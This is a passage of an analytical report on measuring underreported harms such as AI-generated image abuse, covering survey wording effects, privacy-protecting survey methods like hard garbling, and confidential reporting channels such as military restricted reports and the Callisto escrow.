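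### How much the questions matter

Surveys of the same crime can give very different totals depending on how the questions are worded. Someone who would say no to "Were you sexually assaulted?" may say yes to a plain description of what the other person did. A longer list of examples can also remind people of events they had forgotten or had not thought of as crimes.

The US government's change of questionnaire gives an unusually good measure of this effect. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, had already tried the new questions in a field pilot and in cognitive tests, which check how people understand a question. In 2024 it randomly assigned half the sampled households in each area to the old questions and half to the new ones. Any difference between the halves should come from the questionnaire or from chance. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*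 (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the results from the new questions, and the table compares them with Tapp and Coen's results from the old ones.

| Crime in 2024 | Share known to police (old questions) | Estimate, old questions | Estimate, new questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 23.6% | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% |
| Theft other than of vehicles | 25.4% | 10,618,790 | 13,930,220 | +31% |
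| Simple assault | 40.4% | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% |
| Aggravated assault | 69.1% | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% |
| Robbery | 73.4% | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% |
| Car theft | 75.0% | 841,120 | 1,190,520 | +42% |

The new questions produced an estimate of sexual violence 62% higher than the old questions did for the same country and year. The new estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 640,000 to 1.18 million, but even the low end is above the old estimate. The old estimate has its own margin of error, so the true effect of the questions could be much smaller or larger than 62%. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. Car theft is a clear exception, but the general pattern makes sense, because a person who has already described an event to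 the police is less reliant on a well-worded question to remember it and recognise it as a crime.

The wording of the questions also affects the estimated reporting rate. Based on the old questions, the police knew of about 132,000 sexual assaults, or 24% of the total. If they knew of none of the extra cases found with the new questions, the share falls to about 15%. If they knew of the extra cases as often as the others, it stays at 24%. The true share is probably between the two, and it is more likely below 24% than above it if people tend to leave out events they never told anyone about.

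Comparing results from before and after the change in questions can suggest a false trend. The old questions gave an estimate of 481,020 sexual assaults for 2023, and the new ones gave 804,180 for 2025, which looks like a 67% rise in two years. But the new questions alone show a fall from 2024 to 2025, which is small enough to be due to chance. Truman and Tapp warn readers not to compare the two sets of figures. Surveys of AI harms rarely include such a warning, although each research team tends to write its own questions.

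### Surveys of AI-generated image abuse

The largest recent estimate of AI-generated image-based abuse among adults comes from a survey led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that the researchers questioned more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and that 7% had experienced such abuse since turning 18. They counted a person as a victim if someone had used AI to create or alter intimate images of them without consent, shared AI-generated ones without consent, or threatened to release them. Almost 87% of the victims described at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or money. Google funded the project, and RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists the company's trust and safety researchers among the partners.

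Seven percent is far more than an earlier survey found. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in ten countries about deepfake pornography, and 2.2% said they had been victims. The abuse has very likely become more common since then, because the tools are now cheap and easy to use. But the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to growth. Surveys that define the abuse more broadly find much higher rates. Flynn, McCook and colleagues asked 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand about all kinds of image-based sexual abuse, with or without AI, and 37.7% had experienced some of it since they were 16. The Refuge survey found 18% among British women, and 31% among those aged 16 to 24.

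More men than women in the RMIT survey said they had experienced the abuse (10.2% against 3.8%), which is the survey's most surprising result. Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Nearly all the victims in the lawsuits and press stories about Grok are women, so either male victims are much less likely than female victims to appear in public records, or the survey counted something different from what those records contain.

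Threats may explain part of the gap. In sextortion, someone threatens to release intimate images unless the victim pays or does as they are told, and a scammer can now make those images with AI. An earlier study that Henry co-wrote also found that more men than women in Australia were victims of sextortion (18.8% of men and 13.1% of women, according to The New Daily, 2024). The RMIT survey would count as victims both a man who deletes a threatening message with a crude fake attached and a woman whose classmates have passed a fake nude around the whole school. Separate figures for making, sharing and threatening to share these images would show whether threats help explain the gap.

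Careless answers may also explain some of the gap. PsyPost, describing what appears to be the same survey, notes that all the data are self-reported. A market research firm recruited the participants, and people who answer surveys for such firms sometimes click through without reading. But carelessness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because about 6.7% of the men who had never experienced the abuse would have had to say that they had, while no women made the same mistake.

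A survey of teenagers found a similar pattern. Researchers at Adelaide University surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that girls experienced more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be the targets when AI was involved. AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases where someone shared sexual images without consent.

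In this survey, only 13.2% of victims had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, while 18.7% had told an AI chatbot. These figures cover all online sexual abuse, not just cases involving AI. Because the 13.2% combines several kinds of recipient, the share who told the police can be no higher and is probably much lower. Teenagers may prefer a chatbot because it will not notify their parents or school, or because it is already open on their phone. Conversations with a chatbot do not normally reach any public record.

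The best-known number from the Australian study counts victims together with their close friends. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), published on the Australian politician's website, reports that at least one in 25 of the teenagers had either experienced sexual abuse involving AI or had a close friend who had. The share who were victims themselves must be smaller. Suppose every teenager has five close friends and knows what has happened to each of them, and that victims are scattered at random. Each answer would then cover six people, so about 0.7% of teenagers would be victims. If victims often hide the abuse from their friends, the real share is higher. The one in 25 figure is a useful indication of how many teenagers the problem affects, directly or through a close friend, but multiplying it by the number of teenagers in Australia would not give the number of victims.

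### From a survey to a reporting rate

An analyst can combine a survey with a hotline's records to estimate how many victims the hotline misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million adults and a survey finds that 0.5% of them, or 50,000 people, experienced image-based sexual abuse in the past year. If 2,000 adults contacted the national hotline about such abuse in the same year, the reporting rate is 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%.

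This assumes that everyone answers the survey truthfully. Some victims will not tell even an interviewer about the abuse, perhaps because a parent or partner is in the next room. If the 50,000 are only the 60% of victims who say yes, the real number is 50,000 / 0.6, or about 83,000, and the reporting rate falls to 2.4%. The people who hide the abuse from interviewers are probably often the same people who hide it from hotlines, so the survey will tend to overstate the share of victims who report to a hotline. Some survey methods conceal each person's answer even from the interviewer, which may lead more victims to answer truthfully.

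People who are not victims can also say yes. They may misread the question, click at random, or count something that happened three years ago. When a harm is rare, even a low rate of these errors can greatly inflate the estimate, because non-victims far outnumber victims. Suppose that 0.5% of adults are victims and all of them say so, but 0.3% of everyone else wrongly says yes too. About 0.8% of respondents then say yes (0.5% + 0.3% × 99.5%). The analyst estimates 80,000 victims instead of 50,000 and puts the hotline's reporting rate at 2.5% instead of 4%.

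| Error in the survey | Victims according to the survey | Real victims | Reporting rate according to the survey (hotline) | Real reporting rate (hotline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 40% of victims say no | 50,000 | 83,000 | 4% | 2.4% |
| 0.3% of non-victims say yes | 80,000 | 50,000 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Both | 60,000 | 50,000 | 3.3% | 4% |

In the last row, the two errors nearly cancel out, so the estimate of 60,000 is close to the true number. But half of the people counted as victims are not victims. If the researchers then asked them how the abuse had affected them or why they had not reported it, half of the answers would be worthless.

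An analyst who knows the size of both errors can correct for them:

real share = (measured share − false yes rate) / (share of victims who say yes − false yes rate)

Nobody knows these rates exactly, and for a rare harm the result is very sensitive to them. If the measured share is 0.5% and 60% of victims say yes, the formula gives about 83,000 victims when no non-victims say yes, but about 17,000 when 0.4% of them do. The hotline's reporting rate then rises from 2.4% to 12%. Follow-up questions can reduce the number of false yes answers, because a person who clicked yes by accident will struggle to say when it happened and what the image showed. The detailed crime reports in the US survey should help for the same reason. False yes answers matter less when a harm is common. A false yes rate of 0.3% would account for only a small part of the 7% in the RMIT survey.

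Sampling adds more uncertainty. In a survey of 7,200 people, a share of 0.5% means 36 people. With the margin of error, that share could be from about 0.34% to 0.66%, which puts the hotline's reporting rate between 3% and 6% even if everyone answers correctly. Anyone reporting this estimate honestly would give the range and add that the true figure could fall outside it if some people answered incorrectly.

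Victims may also be missing from the sample. Truman and Tapp report that in the 2025 US survey, 53% of eligible households took part and 78% of eligible people in those households gave interviews, so about 41% of the intended sample was interviewed. Statisticians can give extra weight to groups that took part less often, such as young men, but they cannot adjust in the same way for victims who refused because they did not want to talk about what had happened. The survey also leaves out people living in institutions.

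The hotline and the survey must also count the same thing. Tapp and Coen estimate that about 4.2 million people, or 1.45% of Americans aged 12 or over, experienced violent crime in 2024, but they count 6.7 million victimisations because some people were victims more than once. A hotline may log every call or every image rather than every person. If the 2,000 in the example were calls and each victim called twice, only 1,000 victims reached the hotline, a reporting rate of 2%.

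The survey and the hotline data must also cover the same period. The RMIT figure can't be used directly because it includes any abuse since a person turned 18. Seven percent of 10 million adults is 700,000 people, and dividing the hotline's 2,000 contacts by that number gives a reporting rate of about 0.3%. But most of those people may have suffered the abuse in earlier years, and some may have contacted the hotline then. Comparing several years of abuse with one year of reports makes the reporting rate look much lower than it is.

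Dividing the 7% by a number of years does not give a reliable yearly rate. A 50-year-old respondent answers for 32 years of adult life and a 19-year-old for one or two, while the tools that make convincing fakes have existed for less than a decade and have spread fastest in the past few years. Some people have also been victims in more than one year. To estimate a reporting rate, researchers should ask people whether they were victims in the past 12 months, and then ask those who say yes whether they contacted the hotline during that time.

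## Survey questions that protect each respondent

Some victims hide abuse even from an interviewer, and a promise of secrecy helps only those who believe it. Researchers can also add random errors to the answers, so a leaked "yes" does not prove the person said yes. Because researchers know how often the errors occur, they can still estimate how many people in the group said yes.

### Randomised response

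Stanley Warner proposed the oldest method of this kind, randomised response, in 1965. In a common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 says "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers honestly. The interviewer never sees the die, so a "yes" does not show that the respondent is a victim, as Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012) explain in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*. If 7% of respondents are victims, about 38% will say yes: the third who roll a 1 or a 2, plus 7% of the rest. The researcher can then calculate the 7% from the 38%.

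The dice method works only if people follow the instructions, and many do not. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in which respondents often gave the safest answer regardless of the instructions. A woman whose boss has never touched her may not want to say that he has, even when her roll requires it. Even a small share of such answers makes the estimate far too low. If one in ten of the people who roll a 1 or a 2 say "no" instead of "yes", the estimate falls from 7% to 2%. If one in four do, it falls to minus 5.5%.

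Randomised response also stops protecting victims when people with nothing to report disobey the instruction to say yes, because anyone who still says yes is probably a victim. Boudreau and colleagues expect this to happen in workplaces that repeat the same survey, because workers learn which answer is safe. They add that randomised response has done better than direct questions in large one-off surveys.

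List experiments also leave respondents in control. Half the sample sees a few harmless statements, and the other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true. *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (2025) describes two such experiments on domestic violence among more than 24,000 people in Norway. Both produced a significant drop in reporting, so a more private question does not always lead more victims to report.

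### How hard garbling works

Hard garbling leaves the randomness to a computer:

1. Before the interviews, the computer marks a random share of them, such as 20%.
2. The interviewer explains that the system always records a "yes" as "yes" but sometimes records a "no" as "yes".
3. The respondent answers the question.
4. The computer records "yes" for everyone who said yes and for everyone whose interview it had marked. It records "no" for the rest.

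Respondents have no instruction to disobey. Even if every one of them says no, the file will still contain some "yes" answers.

The method protects the recorded answer, but in a phone survey the interviewer still hears the real one, which randomised response would have hidden. Respondents must also trust the researchers to flip answers as promised, whereas in randomised response they can see the die themselves. Boudreau and colleagues therefore think randomised response may suit a one-off survey by an organisation that people have little reason to trust.

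If the computer flips a share *g* of the "no" answers, and *y* is the share of all recorded answers that are "yes", then

reported rate = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose *g* is 0.20 and 25.6% of 1,000 recorded answers are "yes". The estimated share of people who said yes is (0.256 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 7%. About 70 people therefore said yes and 930 said no, and the computer changed about 186 of those 930 answers to "yes". Only about 70 of the 256 recorded "yes" answers, or 27%, are real.

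A supervisor who got hold of this file could not prove that any particular worker had reported him. But a recorded "yes" would raise the chance that she had from 7% to 27%, and a vindictive supervisor might act on that. With a flip rate of 1%, about 88% of the recorded "yes" answers would be real, and a worker's denial would be much less believable.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 1.7 percentage points in this example, compared with 0.8 for a direct question that got the same 70 "yes" answers. The margin of error therefore gives a range of 3.6% to 10.4% instead of 5.4% to 8.6%. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about 4,600 respondents.

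Researchers can remove most of this extra noise by having the computer mark exactly 200 of the 1,000 interviews. If it marks each interview independently, it may mark 185 or 215 by chance, while the analyst's formula assumes 200. The analyst still does not know how many of the 70 people who said yes were in marked interviews, where a flip would have changed nothing, but this matters much less. The standard error falls from 1.7 points to about 0.9.

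If the file leaks, fixed flips protect respondents less than independent flips do. Suppose the computer marks exactly two interviews in every batch of ten, and a leaked batch contains five "yes" answers. At least three of those answers must be real. With independent flips, all five could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues say that independent flips may be better where retaliation is a serious danger.

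### The Bangladesh experiment

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory took place in 2021 at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. A 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers had already given reason to suspect that they kept quiet about harassment. Slides by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, report that about 20% of those surveyed had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0.1%. Several people can witness the same incident, so these gaps do not measure underreporting exactly.

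In the experiment, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had harassed them in the past year. For each kind of harassment, they read out a list of acts, and workers answered yes or no without saying which act had occurred. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a 20% flip rate. The percentage increases in the table come from the most recent version, a conference abstract by Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025), and the percentage-point increases come from the 2023 paper.

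| Harassment by supervisor | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Rise under hard garbling | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 4.4 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 4.8 |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 4.5 |

The two largest percentage increases start from very few people. The comparison group had about 400 workers, so 1.5% is about six of them and 1.8% about seven. A handful of different answers would change these increases a great deal, so the rises in percentage points are safer to quote, though they are uncertain too. The standard errors in the 2024 slides give a range of 1 to 9 points for the rise for sexual harassment. The 2023 paper's standard errors, which account for the fixed flips, give a range of 2.5 to 7.

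The results also show that direct questions can distort comparisons between harms. Across all groups combined, 8.7% of workers reported threats and 2.8% reported sexual harassment when asked directly, a ratio of about three to one. Under hard garbling, the figures were 13.5% and 7.7%, a ratio of less than two to one. Rankings of AI harms based on direct surveys may be distorted in the same way, though less than rankings based on counts of news reports.

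Garbling may not explain all of the rise in reporting. Only the garbling script told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and that reassurance could have increased reporting on its own. To check this, the interviewers also asked everyone directly about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups answered alike, so the script had probably not made workers more open in general, though Boudreau and colleagues accept that this check is not conclusive.

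Some workers may also have said yes because they were confused. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one of two questions about the method wrong. When the researchers treated all of these workers as having said no, the rise in reported sexual harassment fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. Other workers may have lied, since the method also lets people deny having made a false accusation. Workers with at least eight years of schooling had more to gain from removing a supervisor because they were more likely to become one, yet they did not respond more strongly to garbling. But the company's executives received only totals, so a false accusation could achieve little. Workers might have more reason to lie if a company began to discipline managers based on the answers.

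The method also depends on careful interviewers. One interviewer entered answers incorrectly, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews.

A larger trial should settle some of these questions. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) plan to survey 5,377 workers, with closely matched reassurances in both scripts. They will compare flip rates of 1% and 20%. If workers understand the protection and care how strong it is, more of them should report at 20%. The survey also asks about fatal accidents at the factory, and the researchers can check the answers against newspapers to see whether garbling produces false "yes" answers. They report that a community survey and a pilot have already replicated the main result. The trial's registration, under the same title (Boudreau, 2026), gives an end date of March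 2026 and lists no results.

### Removing names of teams and supervisors

Some workers in the experiment did not have to name their supervisor or production team, which could reassure them. A July 2022 draft of *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) reported that this raised reports of physical harassment by 279% and of threats by 39%. The 2023 version, however, found only a borderline statistically significant rise of nearly 3 points for physical harassment, and no effect on threats or sexual harassment. According to the 2025 abstract, removing team identifiers does not increase reporting.

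Workers may have assumed that the company could identify them anyway, since it had supplied their phone numbers. Whatever the reason, forms for reporting AI harms could have the same problem. Deleting a field always loses information, and it may not persuade anyone to report. In this case, the researchers could not work out how many managers were responsible without knowing the teams.

### How often a team had a second victim

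Among teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did so. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases. This finding matters for information escrows, which hold a report sealed until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same person.

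However, these percentages are easy to misread because they are based on only about seven workers per team, while teams had 53 workers on average. If 7.7% of a 53-person team would report sexual harassment, that is about four people. If such victims were spread randomly across teams, about 94% of teams with one victim would have at least one more. Two victims in a team may have different harassers, since teams typically have two supervisors. But even if each supervisor had half the team, about 70% of supervisors with one victim in their half would have at least one more.

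The low percentages are a better guide to what happens when few victims use a service. Hearing from seven of 53 workers is like running an escrow that about one victim in eight uses. At that level of use, most people who file a report would never be matched, even if several colleagues had suffered the same thing. The 8% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from zero to about 19%.

The matching rule also matters. The 2022 draft estimated that, with all three kinds of harassment counted together, 57% of teams with at least one reporting worker had at least two. An escrow that matched reports by the person accused, regardless of the kind of abuse, would therefore connect more victims than one that also required the same kind of abuse. Neither would find a match for someone who is the only target of an ex-partner who makes fake nudes.

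### Using protected questions for AI harms

No published study appears to have used randomised response or hard garbling to count victims of an AI harm. Hard garbling is still used mainly in harassment surveys. For example, the research firm dRi used it in a 2026 survey around Dhaka for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The closest studies involving AI ask students whether they cheat with it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with undergraduates in Vietnam. According to The Cheat Sheet's *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, 9.6% admitted cheating when asked directly, while the list experiment estimated 23.7%. These students were hiding their own misconduct, which is a different motive from a victim's fear of exposure. Protected questions also miss victims who do not know that AI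 harmed them. The student surveys have a similar limit, as a researcher who ran one told Kapoor, of UC Berkeley, that students still had to know when their use of AI broke the rules.

Hard garbling can show how common a harm is, but it can't identify the victims. In the earlier example, nobody could tell which 70 of the 256 people had really said yes, so nobody could remove their images, investigate what happened to them or add their cases to an AI incident tracker. A school that learned that 7% of its pupils had been targets of sexual deepfakes could still tell every pupil how to get an image taken down, but it could not fairly punish anyone. For workplaces, VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests responses such as training or a closer yearly review for a manager, and says that dismissal would need further investigation.

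The method also needs a sampling frame, a list of people from which to draw the sample. The Bangladeshi manufacturer had a list of its workers. Schools have lists of pupils, delivery companies have lists of couriers, and benefit agencies have lists of claimants. But the organisation that holds the list may be the one whose AI system does the harm. The manufacturer wanted to know about harassment, but a company that suspects its scheduling software harms workers may prefer not to find out. There is no list of likely targets for deepfakes made by strangers, so researchers would have to sample the general public, most of whom have nothing to report.

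That makes rare harms hard to measure. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a harm that 7% of 1,000 respondents report and for one that 0.5% of 7,200 respondents report. The flip rate is 20%.

| Reported rate and sample | Direct question | Independent flips | Flips fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5% of 7,200 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

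With independent flips, the standard error for the rare harm is larger than the rate, so the survey could not show that the harm exists. Fixing the number of flips solves most of this problem, but it does nothing about confused respondents. In Bangladesh, their answers may have raised the measured rate of sexual harassment by as much as about one percentage point, which would be enough to triple a rate of 0.5%. Protected questions are therefore most promising for harms that are fairly common within a group that researchers can list, such as fake nudes among the pupils of a large school district. A single class is too small, because with 30 pupils, a 7% rate and independent flips, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

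Similar randomness could protect people who report a particular organisation. If an auditor investigates an AI company soon after an employee privately warns the auditor, the company may guess who spoke. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes choosing audits partly at random and limiting how much any one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If the limit is 10 percentage points, watching the audits adds at most 5 points to the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report.

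The simplest way to do this is to follow the reports some of the time and pick a company at random otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that this barely works. With ten companies and the same limit, the auditor would pick the most-reported one at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Their own method adds noise to a running count of reports about each company. It did much better in simulations, and they prove that it becomes reliable once one company leads the others by enough reports. But the limit applies to this method too, so a single report, however serious, could raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points.

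## Confidential, restricted and matched reports: evidence from sexual-violence services

Protected surveys can count victims but cannot help them individually. Victims who want help have to tell somebody, and services for victims of sexual violence offer several ways to do that without making a public complaint.

| Option | Who learns the victim's name | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted report (US military) | Support staff or a healthcare provider | Care, but no investigation |
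| Complaint with legal anonymity | Police, court and usually the accused | An ordinary investigation, with a ban on publishing the name |
| Information escrow | Nobody, until another victim names the same offender | The escrow contacts the victims or forwards their reports |

### Restricted reporting in the US military

Members of the US armed forces can report a sexual assault in two ways. An unrestricted report goes to military criminal investigators, and the victim's commander learns of it. A restricted report goes only to a sexual assault response coordinator, a victim advocate or a healthcare provider. They arrange treatment, counselling and legal advice without telling investigators or commanders. The victim can convert a restricted report into an unrestricted one at any time.

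This secrecy limits what the military learns. According to *Appendix B* from the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), staff do not ask for extensive details or record who the suspect is. The database therefore cannot show whether a hundred restricted reports concern a hundred offenders or ten.

Victims whose reports stay restricted get nearly as much help as those who make unrestricted reports. In the fiscal year to September 2025, staff made an average of 5.7 referrals to services for each victim with a restricted report and 6.5 for each victim with an unrestricted one. Victims with restricted reports can also have a forensic examination, which preserves evidence while they decide what to do. In 2025, 277 of them had one, compared with 255 victims who made unrestricted reports. The figures a year earlier were 190 and 405, and the sudden reversal may reflect a change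 in record-keeping. Some help is hard to give confidentially. For example, a commander cannot approve a victim's transfer to another unit if nobody is allowed to tell him the reason for it. Victims who make unrestricted reports can request a quick transfer, and commanders approved 667 of 687 such requests in 2025.

The military received 3,574 restricted reports in 2025, up from 1,995 in 2016. The table counts converted reports as unrestricted too, as the department does.

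| Fiscal year | Restricted at first | Converted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,750 | 624 (23%) | 5,699 |
| 2020 | 2,712 | 536 (20%) | 5,640 |
| 2021 | 3,098 | 588 (19%) | 6,356 |
| 2022 | 3,682 | 681 (18%) | 5,941 |
| 2023 | 3,600 | 621 (17%) | 5,536 |
| 2024 | 3,596 | 570 (16%) | 5,169 |
| 2025 | 3,574 | 598 (17%) | 5,022 |

It is tempting to credit the restricted option with all 3,574 reports in 2025, but some of these victims would have made an unrestricted report if they had had no other choice. The military offers the option to everyone, so there is no control group to show how many. Call their share *q*. The option then brings in (1 − *q*) × 3,574 victims who would otherwise have told no one in authority, and it changes the number of unrestricted reports by

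598 − *q* × 3,574

This is zero when *q* is about 0.17. If fewer than one in six of these victims would otherwise have gone to investigators, the option increases both investigations and care. If half of them would have, investigators receive about 1,190 fewer reports a year. The true break-even point is somewhat higher than one in six, because the Department of War's *FY25 Appendix D* omits conversions of reports made in earlier years.

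The trend does not establish whether victims are moving from unrestricted to restricted reports. Between 2021 and 2025, unrestricted reports fell by 21%, while the number that stayed restricted rose by 19%. But the military's surveys suggest that the number of victims fell by about 43% over the same period, so the number of unrestricted reports per victim rose. Staff could roughly estimate *q* by asking people who make restricted reports what they would have done without that choice.

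The overall reporting rate is not much help either. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026) estimates that 33% of victims in the armed forces made a report of either kind in 2025, up from 25% in 2023. The rate rose even though the number of reports fell from 7,266 to 6,843, because the survey estimate of victims fell faster, from 29,061 to 20,492. The 33% figure is probably too high, since the reports include assaults from earlier years of service and the survey covers only one year. Protect Our Defenders, an advocacy group, cautions in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting may explain the figures. Fear would explain fewer reports, but it would explain the lower survey estimate only if victims had also become less willing to answer a confidential survey truthfully.

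In the 2025 survey, the three most common reasons for not reporting were that respondents thought nothing would be done, thought the incident was not serious enough, or worried about a backlash from colleagues. Restricted reporting clearly addresses only the worry about backlash. Only 41% of women, compared with 64% of men, said they would trust the military to protect their privacy after an assault.

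### Legal anonymity

In some countries, a victim can seek an investigation and still keep her name out of the newspapers. In England and Wales, it is a crime to publish anything likely to identify the complainant in a rape case, or in most other sexual offence cases, during her lifetime. The ban applies as soon as she makes the allegation, without her having to ask a judge. It also protects people when someone shares intimate images of them, real or fake, without their consent. American victims who sue have to ask for permission to use a pseudonym and may not get it, although the plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI* did.

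A ban on publishing a complainant's identity does not protect them from people who already know it, who usually include the accused and may include an employer or a school. The ban is most useful against the risk that strangers will search for the images, which matters more to victims of sexual deepfakes than to most other complainants.

There is little good evidence on whether legal anonymity leads more victims to report. Police in England and Wales record many times more rapes than they did when Parliament introduced anonymity for rape complainants in 1976, but legal definitions, police recording and public attitudes have all changed since then. A convincing study would compare places that introduced anonymity at different times and use surveys to check whether the number of victims had also changed.

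### Information escrow and Callisto

The first person to accuse a powerful man may face disbelief and retaliation alone, so each victim has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. In a 2012 article, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called this problem the first-mover disadvantage and proposed information escrows as a way around it. An escrow keeps reports sealed until an agreed condition is met, then sends them to a trusted intermediary.

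Doleac (2026) points out in *A Terrible Human Problem* that a match between reports could change a victim's decision in two ways. Independent reports about the same person make each one more credible, and some victims who would not come forward for themselves will do so to protect others.

Callisto, an American nonprofit founded in 2011, built the best-known escrow for sexual-assault reports and originally sold the software to colleges. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes how a student could write a report and ask the system to hold it until another student named the same person. The system then sent both reports to the college's Title IX office, which handles complaints under the US law against sex discrimination in education. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) cite Callisto's own finding that users were six times more likely to report and three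 times more likely to seek support. But people who look for a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report, so the software may explain only part of the difference.

Few colleges bought Callisto's system. In Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, says that Title IX offices lacked the budget. In her opinion, they also did not want to find repeat offenders, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Students wanted to know about a match before they approached the college.

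In October 2023 Callisto therefore opened a new version, Callisto Vault, directly to anyone with a college email address. Matching worked like this:

1. The victim entered the state where the assault happened and whatever she knew of about a dozen identifiers for the offender, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. Her device encrypted these before sending them.
2. If another victim entered the same identifier, Callisto's staff learned that there was a match. They could see the victims' states and colleges, but neither the victims' names nor the offender's.
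3. A legal options counsellor, bound by confidentiality, checked the match and contacted each victim separately. Either could decline to talk.
4. The counsellor explained the criminal, civil and college procedures, and put the victims in touch with each other if both agreed.

Callisto Vault never sent anything to the police or the college. The old system had asked victims to agree in advance to a joint report, whereas the new one let them decide after they learned that someone else had named the same person. That probably made filing less frightening, but it also meant that a match might not lead to a complaint.

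Callisto's service is no longer available. The organisation announced in 2024 that it would close for lack of money, but then raised about a million dollars and continued. Ryan (2026), a board member, writes in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked* that the portal shut earlier in 2026. She wrote on October 28 that the organisation would disappear unless it found major funding within about a month. Doleac's article, published the same month, still describes the service as open.

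Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Callisto's matching worked. In *Sending up the Batsignal and asking for help*, Ryan says that people had created accounts at more than 300 colleges by 2024. Ryan also says that Callisto served 21 million people, but that figure appears to include everyone with an eligible email address. Callisto later reported accounts in 49 states and matches of three or more victims, but its results page gives no total for accounts or matches. DeTomasi says that encryption and confidentiality made it hard to show funders what the service had achieved.

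The US military publishes totals for a similar scheme, the CATCH programme, which it began in August 2019. Victims, including those who have made only a restricted report, can submit information about the suspect without giving their own names. Investigators at a central office, away from the victim's base, compare the information with other entries and with open investigations. If they find a match, support staff tell the victim, who can decide whether to take part in an investigation. Since a policy change in 2024, people who have made no official report can also use the programme.

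By September 2025 the programme had received 3,571 submissions and found 203 matches. The share of submissions that had matched was about 6% if every match linked a submission to an open investigation, or about 11% if every match linked two submissions. The rate rose from about 5.2 matches per 100 submissions in earlier years to 8.4 in fiscal 2025. One likely reason is that each new submission can be matched against more earlier ones. An escrow that closes after a few years loses this advantage and can no longer tell victims who filed early about another victim.

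### The chance of a match

Suppose an offender has *k* victims, and each files with probability *s*, independently of the others. A match needs at least two of them, so its probability is one minus the chance that nobody files and the chance that exactly one does:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s)^k − k × s × (1 − s)^(k − 1)

| Victims of the offender | 5% of victims file | 20% file | 50% file |
|---|---|---|---|
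| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% | 81% |
| 10 | 9% | 62% | 99% |

When few victims file, doubling the filing rate nearly quadruples the chance of a match, so publicity for the service matters a great deal. On its home page, Callisto states that 6% of student survivors report to a Title IX office or the police. If only 6% of victims filed with an escrow, the chance of a match for an offender with five victims would be about 3%.

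Only 49% of the college students surveyed in Survivors + Allies' *Survivors Allies Final Report* (2026) knew of confidential advocates, compared with 66% who knew of the campus police. If only 49% of victims know about a channel, *s* cannot exceed 0.49, however safe the channel is. For a matching system to work, victims also have to enter the same identifier for the perpetrator. If one gives an Instagram account and another a phone number, the system won't match their reports.

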